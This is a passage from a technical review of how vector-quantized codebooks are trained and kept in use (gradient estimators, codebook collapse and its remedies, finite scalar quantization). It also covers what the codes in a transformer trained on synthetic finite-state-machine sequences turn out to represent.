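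|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-VAE, ordinary distance | 1,024 | 106.1 | 85.7 | 100% | 97% |
| VQ-VAE, cosine similarity | 1,024 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 75% | 91% |
| VQ-VAE, ordinary distance | 8,192 | 19.0 | 16.5 | 100% | 99% |
| VQ-VAE, cosine similarity | 8,192 | 26.0 | 24.2 | 31% | 38% |
| VQGAN | 1,024 | 7.3 | 4.6 | 95% | 98% |
| VQGAN for latent diffusion | 8,192 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 15% | 86% |
| VQGAN for latent diffusion | 16,384 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 2% | 27% |
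| ViT-VQGAN | 8,192 | 29.2 | 11.2 | 0.3% | 2.2% |

The r-FID fell in every row. Some of the largest gains came where the straight-through estimator had left nearly all the codes unused, so part of the benefit probably comes from fixing codebook collapse. That can't explain all of it, because the VQGAN with 1,024 codes was already using 95% of them and its r-FID still fell from 7.3 to 4.6. Quantization error usually fell too, by a factor of 50 in the model with 16,384 codes, though it rose slightly in the ViT-VQGAN. In the first row, the reconstruction loss on held-out images also got a little worse, from 0.115 to 0.122.

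The rows with cosine similarity are the most relevant to codebook features, which also choose codes by cosine similarity. These rows show the smallest proportional gains. Cosine lookup may already remove some of the problems that the rotation trick fixes, but two models are too few to tell.

The trick adds almost no overhead to training, because the formula for $R$ does not require storing the full matrix. Fifty and colleagues detected no difference in training time, but they expect the trick to do worse than the straight-through estimator when vectors or codes are forced close to zero length. The angle between an input and its code can then exceed 90 degrees, and the gradient that reaches the input can point against the gradient at the code.

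### Sampling and noise

Another family of methods makes the choice of code random during training, so that the network's average output changes smoothly with the input. The best known is Gumbel-softmax. The network gives each code a score $s_i$, adds random noise $g_i$ from a particular distribution (the Gumbel), and turns the results into weights:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp\big((s_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((s_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

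The output is the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i c_i$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how close this comes to selecting a single code. Training usually begins with a high temperature and lowers it until nearly all the weight falls on one code.

The weights have ordinary gradients, but the choice of temperature trades bias against noise. Suppose two codes have noisy scores of 2 and 1. At $\tau = 1$ their weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so the later layers train on a mixture that they won't receive once the network makes hard choices, which introduces a bias. At $\tau = 0.1$ the first code has more than 99.99% of the weight, so the mixture is almost a hard choice. But the derivative of that weight with respect to the code's score is then about 0.0005, compared with 2.5 if the two scores were equal. Most samples therefore carry almost no gradient and a few carry a very large one, which makes the estimate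 noisy.

Fifty and colleagues included Gumbel-softmax in three of their comparisons, and the rotation trick outperformed it in all three. On the VQ-VAE with 8,192 codes and ordinary distance, Gumbel-softmax had an r-FID of 28.6, against 19.0 for the straight-through estimator. On the first latent-diffusion VQGAN, the scores were close, at 0.60 for Gumbel-softmax and 0.53 for straight-through. On the second, where the straight-through model had collapsed to 2% of its codes, Gumbel-softmax was much better, at 1.7 against 5.0.

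Score-function estimators sample a single code and weight the gradient of its log-probability by the resulting loss. On average, this gives the correct gradient of the expected loss, but the estimates are very noisy because they use only the size of the loss, not how it changes with the code's position. A network can instead output a weighted average of codes without sampling, which gives smooth gradients with little noise. However, unless the weights settle on one code, the layer passes on continuous quantities, so there are no discrete states to read.

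Noise substitution avoids choosing during training in a different way. It adds to $e$ a random vector exactly as long as the quantization error:

$$\tilde q = e + \|e - q\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

where $v$ is random noise. For $e = (1, 0)$ and $q = (0.8, 0.6)$ the error is 0.63 long, so the later layers receive a point on a circle of radius 0.63 around $e$. The length $\|e - q\|$ has a gradient with respect to both the input and the code, so the task loss trains the codes directly and the method needs no codebook loss. The cost is that the later layers train on noisy continuous vectors and first meet real codes when training ends. If real quantization errors tend to point in particular directions, random noise is a poor stand-in for them.

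### Keeping the estimator and correcting its surroundings

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2023), in *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator*, trace unstable training mainly to a mismatch between where the inputs and the codes lie. They attribute this partly to the fact that only chosen codes get a gradient, and partly to the commitment loss treating inputs and codes unequally. Their first remedy expresses every code through a shared shift and scale, so that a gradient to one code moves the whole codebook towards the inputs. Their second, alternating optimization, is meant to reduce the error in the copied gradient. It trains the encoder to produce vectors close to the codes, and separately trains the decoder to do its task from a fixed set of codes, so that training depends less on sending the decoder's gradient back through the lookup. Their tests cover image generation and image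 classification.

Chang and colleagues extend the idea of moving all the codes together. During training, they pass the codebook through a small transformer, so a gradient that reaches any code affects all of them. After training, they keep only the transformed codes. In their toy experiment, this replaced the spiral with a nearly straight path. On ImageNet, with 16,384 codes of 256 numbers each, their r-FID was 1.30 after 40 passes through the data, compared with 9.21 for an earlier model with the same codebook size and width. Their method does not change the straight-through formula, so the result is evidence that much of the trouble blamed on the copied gradient comes from how the codebook trains.

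*Generalized Radius And Integrated Codebook Transforms For Differentiable Vector Quantization* (GRIT-VQ) proposes a replacement for the straight-through estimator, which it criticizes for tying the size of each update to the gap between input and code. GRIT-VQ keeps the hard choice of code in the forward pass, but its backward pass moves inputs along the line towards their code by an amount that a radius controls.

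### What codebook features do

Tamkin and colleagues say their straight-through estimator passes gradients only to the codes the network chose. In the VQ-VAE formula, the task loss sends no gradient to any code. The ablations by Tamkin and colleagues confirm that the language-model loss does reach the codes, because including it changed the results when they froze each network and trained only its codebooks. The Wikipedia model predicted 31% of next tokens correctly with the original loss and 28% with the reconstruction loss alone. On the TokFSM sequences, the share of valid transitions was 58% with the original loss and 43% with the reconstruction loss alone. The children's-story model did worse with the original loss, at 47% against 52%.

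They give no formula for the backward pass when the codebook sums $k$ codes. The simplest rule that fits their description is

$$\hat a = \sum_{i \in S} c_i + \big(a - \text{sg}(a)\big)$$

where $a$ is the activation after layer norm. The bracket is zero when the network runs. In the backward pass, the gradient $g$ that arrives at the sum goes unchanged to each of the chosen codes and also to $a$. Under plain gradient descent each of the $k$ codes then takes the same step, so their sum moves $k$ times as far as any one of them. From $a$ the gradient continues through layer norm, which is an ordinary differentiable function. Lengthening an activation doesn't change its layer norm, so the gradient that comes out the other side has no component along the activation, and never pushes it to grow or shrink.

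The language-model loss shapes the codes in these models, so a code need not be the average of the activations that select it, whereas in a VQ-VAE that updates its codes with moving averages, it roughly is.

The method also has no commitment loss. Removing the stop-gradient from its reconstruction loss would in effect add one as strong as the codebook loss. Tamkin and colleagues saw damage without the stop-gradient, but this doesn't show whether a weaker commitment loss, such as the VQ-VAE's with its weight of 0.25, would also have done harm. An autoencoder's encoder only has to produce vectors for the codebook, whereas a pretrained attention head already produces vectors that later layers have learned to use.

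Without a commitment loss, the codebook's input and output may be far apart. In the small Hugging Face model that shortens its vectors from 32.0 to 19.4, they must be at least 12.6 apart, which is 39% of the input's length. The gradient computed at the output then only roughly approximates the gradient at the input, though part of the gap is only a change of scale.

Nearly all the estimator comparisons above come from image autoencoders, and their rankings may not carry over to transformers. An image autoencoder has one codebook, and all the information the decoder receives about the image passes through it. In a transformer with codebooks on its attention heads, the residual stream bypasses every codebook, so gradients can reach an early layer without passing through an estimator. But every gradient that reaches the weights inside a head has passed through that head's own codebook, and the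 parts that arrive through later heads have passed through several. Errors in the copied gradient could therefore matter less than in an autoencoder, because of the bypass, or more, because some gradients pass through several codebooks.

The ablations of Tamkin and colleagues don't settle this, since they vary which weights are trained and on which loss, but not the estimator. They do show that the straight-through estimator works well enough to train 24 layers of codebooks end to end. Applying the rotation trick to such a model would be simple, because the formula needs only an input and an output, and the sum of $k$ codes can replace $q$. It would also multiply the gradient at each codebook by the ratio of the two lengths, about 0.6 in the small model mentioned above, so the learning rate might need adjusting.

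## Why do many codes go unused, and what keeps them in use?

Training adjusts only the codes that inputs select, so an unselected code stays where it is. In a large codebook, most codes can go unselected. Tamkin and colleagues measured how many did in a four-layer transformer trained on their synthetic TokFSM sequences, with $k = 1$ and a codebook of 10,000 codes on every attention head and every MLP block. They ran the trained model on 10,240 sequences of 128 tokens and called a code dead if none of these 1.3 million tokens selected it.

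| Layer | Active codes, each of 4 heads | Active codes, MLP block | Share of the layer's 50,000 codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 to 49 | 11 | 0.4% |
| Second | 293 to 657 | 1,027 | 5.6% |
| Third | 1,103 to 3,071 | 943 | 16% |
| Fourth | 282 to 1,233 | 247 | 5.5% |

In total, 13,855 of the model's 200,000 codes were active, or 7%.

Some unused codes are unavoidable because a layer can have fewer things to distinguish than it has codes. The first MLP codebook had only 11 active codes. The model runs each layer's heads and MLP block in parallel, so the first MLP block receives only the embedding of the current token. The sequences consist of ten digits, which together with one special token would account for all 11 codes. Later layers have more to represent, but far fewer than 10,000 things. The sequences contain 100 states and 686 combinations of a state with the digit that follows it,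 so a perfect predictor would have to distinguish about 800 situations. The MLP codebooks in the second and third layers had 1,027 and 943 active codes, which is close to that number, so most of the dead codes in this model were probably surplus.

Use is also very uneven among the codes that survive. When Tamkin and colleagues ranked the codes in the one-layer children's-story model by how often they were active, use fell off roughly as a power law, with a few codes active extremely often and many hardly ever. They compare the pattern to Zipf's law for words, under which the second most common word in a language appears about half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. (Their caption and appendix are inconsistent about whether the model had codebooks only on its heads or also on its MLP block.)

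### Two measures of use

The simplest measure is the share of codes used, the number of codes selected at least once divided by the codebook size $C$. The other is the effective number of codes. If $p_i$ is code $i$'s share of all selections, it is

$$C_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i} p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

When $m$ codes have equal shares and the rest have none, this equals $m$. Uneven shares lower it.

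A codebook of four codes with shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% counts as fully used by the first measure, but its effective number is only 1.18 because nearly all selections go to one code. Similarly, if 10,000 codes followed Zipf's law exactly, all of them would be in use, but the most common would take 10% of the selections and the effective number would be about 740.

The effective number isn't enough by itself either, because it doesn't show how many codes are dead. A ten-code codebook that uses five codes equally and never uses the other five has an effective number of 5. A codebook in which one code takes 58% of the selections and the other nine split the rest equally has about the same effective number, but no dead codes.

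*Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting both the share of codes used and the effective number of codes. In one of its experiments, the two measures ranked two methods in opposite order. The experiment swapped only the quantizer in a pretrained image model, so every method had to represent the same vectors. With 8,192 codes, a codebook updated by moving averages used 99.8% of them, but its effective number was 2,499. A codebook that relocates its idle codes had a higher effective number, 3,589, while using 73.9% of its codes. It also reconstructed images better, with an r-FID of 1.00 compared with 1.15 for moving averages (lower is better).

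The share of codes used also depends on how much data it is measured on. In the rotation-trick experiments described earlier, Fifty and colleagues counted the codes used in one batch. Other papers count over a whole validation set. ImageNet's has 50,000 images, so at 256 vectors per image, a code counts as used if even one of 12.8 million vectors selects it. Using 100% of codes by that measure is a weak standard, and the figure is not comparable with one for a single batch.

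### Why codes drop out

Chang, Qin and colleagues attribute collapse to sparse updates, since only selected codes are updated. Larger batches make the updates less sparse. Chang and colleagues trained their image model on batches of 128 images, or 32,768 vectors, with a codebook of 16,384 codes, so each code was selected twice per step on average. In the Wikipedia model of Tamkin and colleagues, each step covered 24,576 tokens and each head selected eight codes per token, so each code was selected about 20 times per step on average. Codebook features should therefore suffer less from sparse updates than image models do, though we can infer little about the rarest codes from an average.

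Sparse updates lead to codebook collapse only in combination with another problem. The two main candidates are codes that start out in poor positions and activations that shift during training.

One reason codes go unused is a poor starting position. Suppose activations are single numbers, in three groups at 10, 12 and 14, and the codes start at 0, 2 and 4. All three groups select the code at 4, which moves to their average, 12. The codes at 0 and 2 are never selected, so they never move. Fang and colleagues tested this effect at a larger scale, drawing the codes from a bell curve centred on zero and the activations from the same curve, shifted. With no shift, all the methods they compared did well. With a shift of 5, plain vector quantization, moving averages, repositioning idle codes and a linear mapping of the codebook all did badly. In another test, they scattered activations over one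 disc and codes over a second disc of the same size. Sliding the discs together raised the share of codes used from 2% to 100% and the effective number of codes from 3.8 to 345.

The other possible cause is drift. The layers before the codebook are still training, so the activations move while the unselected codes stay fixed. Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026) call this the root cause of collapse in *Beyond Stationarity*. In their argument, two inputs have different codes. A training step on the first input changes the encoder's weights, which also moves the encoder's output for the second input. The second input's code does not move, because it was not selected in that step. If the output moves far enough, it becomes nearer to another code, and the old one may never be selected again.

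Codes can go unused when activations move too far before the codes can follow. Suppose that three codes sit at 0, 2 and 4, exactly on three groups of activations. If the encoder shifts every activation by 0.9, each group is still nearest to its own code, and the codes can catch up. If it shifts them by 1.2, the groups lie at 1.2, 3.2 and 5.2. The first group now selects the code at 2, and the other two both select the code at 4. Those codes settle at 1.2 and 4.2, while the code at 0 stays unused. The mean squared error, which was zero before the shift, is 0.67 after the codes settle.

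Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a feedback loop in *NSVQ*. Dead codes leave the remaining codes farther from the activations, which makes the copied gradient less accurate. The encoder then moves around more, and more codes fall out of use. They tested this by multiplying the encoder's learning rate by factors from 0.1 to 10. In ordinary training, a higher rate made more image positions change code between checkpoints, the share of codes in use collapsed, and r-FID became far worse. With two protections that keep idle codes near the activations, the encoder still drifted more as its learning rate rose, but code use and r-FID barely changed. If the high learning rate had damaged the autoencoder for reasons unrelated to its codebook, the protected runs should have failed too.

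The same group also tested whether collapse requires poor initialisation. They trained an autoencoder without a quantizer until it converged, placed the codes at the cluster centres of its vectors, and then switched the quantizer on. The share of codes in use still declined while the encoder kept changing, so good initialisation does not prevent collapse. The experiment does not completely isolate drift, since switching on the quantizer also changes what the decoder receives. *NSVQ* (June 2026) describes drift more cautiously than *Beyond Stationarity* (February 2026), as a key driver of collapse. Fang and colleagues trace collapse to a mismatch between where the activations lie and where the codes lie. This is compatible with the drift account, because drift and poor initialisation both produce such a mismatch.

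Several of these methods have similar names. *Beyond Stationarity* introduces NS-VQ, for "non-stationary". *NSVQ*, from the same research group, develops the idea into a different training procedure. The noise-substitution method described earlier is also called NSVQ, but it is older and unrelated. FVQ is the method of Chang and colleagues, while FSQ is finite scalar quantization, which has no learned codebook.

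### Placing and re-placing codes

K-means clustering can give the codes better starting positions. It finds a set of centres that minimises the squared distance from sample activations to their nearest centre, and the codes can start at those centres. However, this positions the codes for the activations as they were at the start of training, and the experiment in *NSVQ* shows this limitation.

Replacement repeats the repair during training by counting how often each code is selected and moving those below a threshold. SoundStream, a neural audio compressor, replaces rarely used codes with random vectors from the current batch. *NSVQ* instead replaces them with copies of a heavily used code, optionally adding a little noise, once per pass through the data. In the three-group example, moving the dead code from 0 to 5.2 gives each group its own code again. The code at 4.2 then represents only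 the group at 3.2 and moves there, and the error returns to zero.

Replacing idle codes helps, but may not keep enough of a very large codebook in use. Fang and colleagues trained VQ-VAEs on ImageNet with several update rules, including Online VQ, which moves idle codes near current activations.

| Update rule | Used, of 16,384 codes | Used, of 50,000 codes | Used, of 100,000 codes |
|---|---|---|---|
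| Plain VQ | 2.5% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Moving averages | 14.5% | 16.8% | 3.0% |
| Online VQ | 22.2% | 9.9% | 4.1% |
| Distribution matching | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Plain VQ used roughly 400 codes at every codebook size, so making the codebook six times larger did not increase the number in use. Online VQ used several thousand codes, but with a 100,000-code codebook, one forward and backward pass through the quantizer took 10.6 seconds, compared with 0.66 seconds for plain VQ.

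*NSVQ* also tries to prevent codes from dying. It adds a loss that pulls unselected codes towards the current activation $e$, with a strength that depends on how close they already are. Up to a constant factor, and with $s$ the index of the selected code,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NS}} = \sum_{j \neq s} p_j\,\|e - c_j\|^2, \qquad p_j = \frac{\exp(-\|e-c_j\|^2/\tau)}{\sum_i \exp(-\|e-c_i\|^2/\tau)}$$

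Training treats the weights $p_j$ as constants, so the loss can only pull codes toward activations. The layer still passes on one code. With the paper's setting of $\tau = 0.35$, the activation group at 1.2 in the three-group example gives the abandoned code at 0 a weight of 9%, which is enough to pull it toward the group. The code at 4, almost three units away, gets essentially no weight.

On ImageNet images of 128 by 128 pixels, with 65,536 codes, this loss raised the share of codes used from 1.4% to 99.1% and cut the r-FID from 3.74 to 2.58. Adding replacement brought use to 100% and r-FID to 2.24. Reviving the last 0.9% of codes is unlikely to explain that much improvement, so replacement probably also helped by moving codes to better positions. The full method then freezes the encoder once its outputs stop getting closer to the codes, trains the codebook and decoder against those fixed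 outputs, and finishes with adversarial training to sharpen the images, reaching an r-FID of 2.10.

### Narrower codes and normalised codes

Lower-dimensional codes are much easier to keep in use. Chang and colleagues list two versions of the LlamaGen image tokenizer, each with 16,384 codes. The version with 8-dimensional codes used 97% of them and had an r-FID of 2.19. The version with 256-dimensional codes used 0.29%, or about 48 codes, and had an r-FID of 9.21. *NSVQ* reports that VQGAN-FC used all of its 65,536 codes at 8 dimensions but only 1.4% at 128, no better than an ordinary codebook. In tests on small images, Fang and colleagues also found that use generally fell as they increased the code dimension from 2 to 32, most steeply for plain VQ.

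Geometry probably explains part of why many codes go unused. In a high-dimensional space, the distances from one activation to a set of random codes are similar, and the few codes closest to the centre of the activations are nearest to many of them. Those codes receive most of the selections and updates. In a low-dimensional space, different regions have different nearest codes.

A network can keep wide activations and still use narrow codes by projecting each activation down to a few numbers before the lookup and back up afterwards. However, the codes can't capture any information that the first projection drops.

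Normalising activations and codes to length 1 is a related remedy. The squared distance between them is then $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so the nearest code is the one with the highest cosine similarity. Fang and colleagues plotted the codebooks of trained VQ-VAEs and found that, under both plain VQ and moving averages, most codes had gathered near the origin, where they were largely inactive. With a cosine lookup, a code can't go unused because of its length, but it still can because of its direction, so normalising doesn't reliably keep codes in use. In Fifty and colleagues' experiments, the straight-through VQ-VAE with 8,192 codes used all of them when it chose by distance but fewer than a third when it chose by cosine.

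Codebook features partly apply both remedies, through cosine lookup and through 64-number codes on attention heads and in the grouped MLP codebooks. The image results suggest that the 1,024-number codes of the ungrouped MLP codebooks would be the hardest to keep in use, which may be part of why grouping improved the MLP models. This is a guess, because Tamkin and colleagues report counts of active codes only for the synthetic model.

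### Moving the whole codebook at once

If the codes in use could pull the others along, no code would fall behind. Several methods, including the shared transformations described earlier, arrange this by computing every code from one function. The simplest such function is a linear map, as in a method called SimVQ. It keeps a frozen table of base codes $c_j$ and trains only a matrix $W$, and the layer uses $c_j' = c_j W$. Suppose that an activation $e$ selects code $i$. One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ on the squared distance between them moves every code $j$ by

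$$\Delta c_j' = 2\eta\,(c_j \cdot c_i)\,(e - c_i')$$

Every code moves along the same line as the selected one, by an amount proportional to the dot product of their base vectors. Codes with similar base vectors move in the same direction as the selected code, those with perpendicular base vectors don't move, and those with opposite base vectors move in the opposite direction. This keeps more codes in use than updating one at a time, but the codes don't all move together.

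Chang and colleagues found that a linear map kept all 16,384 codes in use at first, but use dropped sharply when the learning rate decayed, which they consider necessary for stable training. With 262,000 codes, use did not stay high even when a five-layer network replaced the matrix. Their own mapping, VQBridge, is the small transformer mentioned earlier. It compresses each group of 16 codes into one vector before the transformer blocks and expands the result back to the full codebook afterwards. With a decaying learning rate, it kept every code in use at both sizes.

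In *Beyond Stationarity*, Lu and colleagues object that a linear map over frozen codes can't reach the positions k-means would choose. With one-dimensional codes, the map is a single multiplier, and no multiplier turns 0, 2 and 4 into 1.2, 3.2 and 5.2. They also use a small transformer as the mapping, which they argue avoids this restriction.

The retraining in *NSVQ* gives a less clear ranking. With 65,536 codes, SimVQ, VQBridge and a third mapping method, VQGAN-LC, all used every code and had r-FIDs of 2.39, 2.43 and 2.39, so the more elaborate mapping had no advantage over the matrix. Each of these papers reports that its own method performs best, and small differences may reflect how carefully the researchers tuned the competitors. In Fang and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, the shared shift and scale of Huh and colleagues, used as a baseline, kept only 6.5% of 16,384 codes in use.

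Using every code did not guarantee better images. Lu and colleagues trained the same image generator on each codebook and measured FID, which compares generated images with real ones (lower is better). The generator scored 20.1 with SimVQ's fully used codebook and 19.6 with an ordinary codebook that had used 1.4% of its codes in the reconstruction tests. The difference is small, and each score came from only 5,000 images, but if code use were what mattered, a seventyfold difference in use should have produced clearly better images.

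### Matching the codes to the activations

Fang and colleagues add a loss that compares the activations as a whole with the codebook as a whole, regardless of which activation selected which code. They summarise each by its mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, as if both were bell-shaped, and minimise the Wasserstein distance between the two. This measures how far one distribution would have to move to become the other:

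$$\mathcal{L}_W = \sqrt{\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \text{tr}\Big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\big(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big)}$$

In one dimension, the 2-Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians is $\sqrt{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2}$, where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Only the codebook receives the gradient, so the loss does not restrict what the encoder can represent.

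In the three-group example, after the sudden shift of 1.2, the activations have a mean of 3.2 and the codes have a mean of 2, with equal spreads. The loss is smallest when every code moves up by 1.2, which puts each one exactly on its group. A shared shift trained only on the selected codes would at first move the codes down instead of up, because the gaps between the three groups and the codes they now select are −0.8, −0.8 and +1.2, which average −0.13.

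In the ImageNet tests above, this method used all 100,000 codes, with an effective number of 93,265, compared with 337 for plain VQ. The reconstruction error fell modestly, from 0.0295 to 0.0223, although the effective codebook size was about 280 times as large. The extra loss added little computation, raising the time for one pass through a 100,000-code quantizer from 0.66 to 0.77 seconds.

A classical result supports the approach. In a large codebook that minimizes squared error, the density of codes is proportional to the density of the activations raised to the power $d/(d+2)$, where $d$ is the dimension of the activations. (Fang and colleagues print the exponent upside down, which does not affect their conclusion.) For the 64-dimensional codes on an attention head, the exponent is 0.97, so the best codebook would follow the distribution of the activations almost exactly. The result assumes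 that the activations spread smoothly over the space. The first MLP block of the synthetic model violates this assumption because it has only 11 possible inputs.

The Wasserstein version, which matches only means and covariances, lost accuracy and left more codes unused when Fang and colleagues drew the activations from two separate clumps and moved the clumps apart. Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares every pair of vectors, handled the clumps better, but its computation grows with the square of the number of vectors. On real images the two methods performed about equally.

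### Grids with no learned codebook

Finite scalar quantization (FSQ), which Fabian Mentzer and colleagues introduced, removes the codebook. The network projects each vector to a few numbers, squashes each into a fixed range and rounds it to one of several levels. With two numbers and the levels −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, the vector $(0.3, -0.7)$ becomes $(0.5, -0.5)$, one of 25 grid points. With six numbers, three at 8 levels and three at 5, the grid has $8^3 \times 5^3 = 64{,}000$ points. The straight-through estimator passes gradients through the rounding.

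A fixed grid has no codes to update, so none can become outdated. The encoder learns to spread its outputs over the points. In the *NSVQ* comparison, an FSQ model with 64,000 grid points used all of them and had an r-FID of 2.80. A related method, which keeps only the sign of each of 16 numbers and so has $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ points, also used them all and scored 2.88. The ordinary codebook that had collapsed to 1.4% use scored 3.74, and the best learned codebook scored 2.10. Grids are therefore an easy way to avoid collapse, but in this test they gave somewhat worse quality than a learned codebook of the same size that stayed in use.

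FSQ fits codebook features poorly. Even two levels per entry would give $2^{64}$ grid points for a 64-number attention activation, so each activation would first have to be projected down to a few dimensions. The grid points would also be fixed, so the layers before the grid would have to learn to send a concept such as fire to a particular point, whereas a learned code can move to the direction that fire already has in the activations. Researchers could still list the tokens that select each point, but neighbouring points share most of their coordinates, so they would be less independent of each other than learned codes. Another way to stop codes from going stale is to learn the codebook once and then freeze it, as key-value bottlenecks do with their keys.

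### Does this matter inside a language model?

Tamkin and colleagues found that models were more accurate when they started with more codes than they would end up using than when they started with fewer. They suggest that dead codes play some role in optimisation. A larger initial codebook may help because its random directions are more likely to include one near any activation the network needs to represent, which training then refines. Codes that are dead at the end may also have been active earlier, while the network was reorganising itself.

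Designers enlarge an image tokenizer's codebook to get finer images, so its dead codes are capacity that the model failed to use. In the synthetic transformer, the 93% of codes that are dead seem to have helped during training but are not needed afterwards. Deleting the codes that no evaluation token selected would shrink the codebooks about fourteenfold without changing the model's output on those tokens. Only an input unlike the evaluation data could have selected a deleted code, and the model would use the nearest remaining code instead.

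Dead codes also reduce how much information a codebook can pass on. A code chosen from 3,071 in use carries at most 12 bits, and one chosen from 11 carries at most 4, compared with 14 if every code were in use.

Equal use, the aim of distribution matching, may be the wrong goal for language. If $k$ is 1 and all 10,000 codes are equally common, each must cover one token in 10,000. A word like "the", roughly one word in twenty of English text, would take about 500 codes, while concepts rarer than one token in 10,000 would have to share codes. A codebook with one code per recognisable concept would follow a power law, because concepts differ so much in frequency. The steep distribution in the children's-story model is therefore not evidence of collapse by itself. It would be a bad sign if some codes stayed dead while others each covered several unrelated things, but the effective number can't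 detect that.

Most of the remedies above come with evidence from image autoencoders, and *Codebook Features* bears directly on only a few of them.

| Remedy | Result on images | Result on transformer activations in *Codebook Features* |
|---|---|---|
| More codes than needed | Plain VQ kept about 400 in use at any size | Better accuracy than starting with fewer |
| K-means starting positions | Use still declined during training | No benefit |
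| Re-placing idle codes | 22% of 16,384 codes in use, up from 2.5% | None reported |
| Narrow codes | 97% to 100% in use at width 8 | Splitting MLP activations raised accuracy; use not reported |
| Cosine lookup | Mixed | In every model, with no comparison to distance |
| Shared mapping | Up to 100% in use | None reported |
| Distribution matching | 100% in use | None reported |
| Fixed grid (FSQ) | 100% in use | None reported |

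At least two things could explain why k-means initialisation fails in codebook features. The first is drift, as fine-tuning changes the activations after the clustering. Drift could be worse in a stack of codebooks than in an autoencoder with one codebook, because changes to the codes at earlier layers also move the activations at later layers. The second applies when $k$ is larger than 1. Each k-means centre approximates a whole activation, so the sum of eight nearby centres is roughly eight times too long unless they are scaled down first.

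Freezing the original network removes the drift caused by changes in its weights, but the frozen Wikipedia model described earlier, which couldn't adapt to the codes, predicted text far less accurately than the jointly trained one. *NSVQ* combines the two approaches, training jointly at first and freezing the encoder at the end. Someone could do the same in a transformer by freezing the original weights for the last part of fine-tuning and training only the codebooks. The activations at layer 1 would then stop changing, but those at layer 24 would keep changing until the 23 codebooks before it had settled.

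## What do the codes turn out to represent?

Tamkin and colleagues can check what the surviving codes in their synthetic transformer stand for, because they designed its training data and know every feature in it. Nobody has a complete list of the features in ordinary text, so labelling a code there depends much more on the reader's judgement.

### A machine with a hundred states

The TokFSM sequences come from a finite state machine, which is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them by fixed rules. This machine has 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. Tamkin and colleagues randomly chose ten transitions out of each state, and the machine takes each with probability 0.1. A training sequence lists 64 states. The transformer receives each digit as a separate token, with no separators between states, so the path 18, 00, 39 becomes the six tokens 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9.

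The information the model needs depends on which digit of a state it has just read. In the sample sequences that Tamkin and colleagues print, state 40 leads to 46, 59, 74 and 87, among others. After reading the 0 of 40, the model has to predict the first digit of the next state, so it needs the current state, 40. If the next digit is 5, predicting the digit after it requires both the 40 and the 5. The task therefore has 686 combinations of state and next digit in addition to its 100 states. There would be 1,000 combinations if any digit could follow any state, but a state's ten exits often share first digits, so on average only about seven different digits can follow.

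Tamkin and colleagues count 128 neurons in each MLP layer, which is the width of the layer's output and of the network's activations. The wider inner layer would have 512 neurons at the usual fourfold expansion. Both counts are smaller than the number of situations, 786, so the network cannot give each situation its own neuron.

They looked most closely at the $k = 1$ model whose dead codes they had counted, because having a single code per codebook makes labelling easiest. This is not their most accurate model, and only 64% of the transitions it generates are valid, compared with 97% for the same network without codebooks.

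### State codes and state-plus-digit codes

| Where the code sits | What it is active on | Example (active digit in bold) |
|---|---|---|
| First MLP block | The digit 1, anywhere | 3**1**-83 |
| Second MLP block | A 9 that follows 4 and 8 | 04-8**9** and 48-**9**0 |
| Third MLP block | The 0 that completes state 40 | 88-4**0**-59 |
| A head in the second layer | Digits after state 44 | The digits following 44 in 44-27 |
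| A head in the third layer | The 9 of state 59, or the digit after it | 40-5**9**-**2**2 |

The 11 active codes in the first MLP block stand for single tokens. In the other three MLP blocks, Tamkin and colleagues found two families of codes. State codes are active on the second digit of a particular state, and state-plus-digit codes are active on a particular digit when it follows a particular state.

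The code for state 40 shows how specific the codes can be. In one sample sequence, it is inactive on 74-05, where the adjacent 4 and 0 belong to different states, but active later on the 0 of 40. The network has therefore learned where the boundaries between states fall, and this code depends on them.

According to Stanford AI Lab's summary of the work, almost every state has its own code in an MLP codebook. When a state code is active, the machine is in the labelled state 97.1% of the time on average, far above the figure for the best single neurons. Tamkin and colleagues also observed anecdotally that the tokens that most strongly activate individual neurons in these layers follow no consistent pattern. At least in this setting, the codebook separates features that the network had spread over many neurons.

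The attention codes look like intermediate steps. To predict what follows "40, then 5", the model needs information about the 40 at the position of the 5, and only an attention head can move it there. One would expect a head that moves information about state 44 in this way to have a code that is active on the digits after 44.

Several heads also have codes that each cover all the states with the same first digit, such as 51, 52 and 53. These codes puzzled Tamkin and colleagues, because the numbering is arbitrary and states that share a first digit don't lead to similar next states. They suggest that such a code could help a later layer identify the state, or could be a by-product with no function. The task makes the first explanation more likely, because on the 1 of 51 the network has to retrieve the previous digit, 5, and a head that does this would have the same output for 51, 52 and 53.

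Not every code fits the scheme. Some are active on a run of two or three digits wherever it falls. For example, the code for 4, 8, 9 in the table covers both state 48 followed by a 9 and state 89 after a state ending in 4. Others showed no pattern that the researchers could identify, even with the full list of features. Information about a state also appears in several places, and one MLP block holds different information on the first digit of a state than on the second. Tamkin and colleagues therefore advise caution about claims that a given layer or head stores a given concept.

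### Purity falls with depth

Tamkin and colleagues call a code pure if it is active on only one state or, for state-plus-digit codes, on only one combination of state and digit. They fed the model every possible opening of two or three digits and measured the share of pure codes in each MLP codebook. The share was very high in what they call the first layer and declined in later ones. That layer is presumably the second MLP block, because they number layers from zero and the first block's 11 codes are too few to distinguish 100 states.

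The test covers only the openings of sequences, where the first digit always begins a state. The code for 4, 8, 9 could pass as pure, because the test includes 48-9 but never reaches the second state of 04-89. The paper also describes the three-digit openings inconsistently. The text refers to valid combinations, but a caption gives 1,000, of which 314 would be transitions that the machine never makes.

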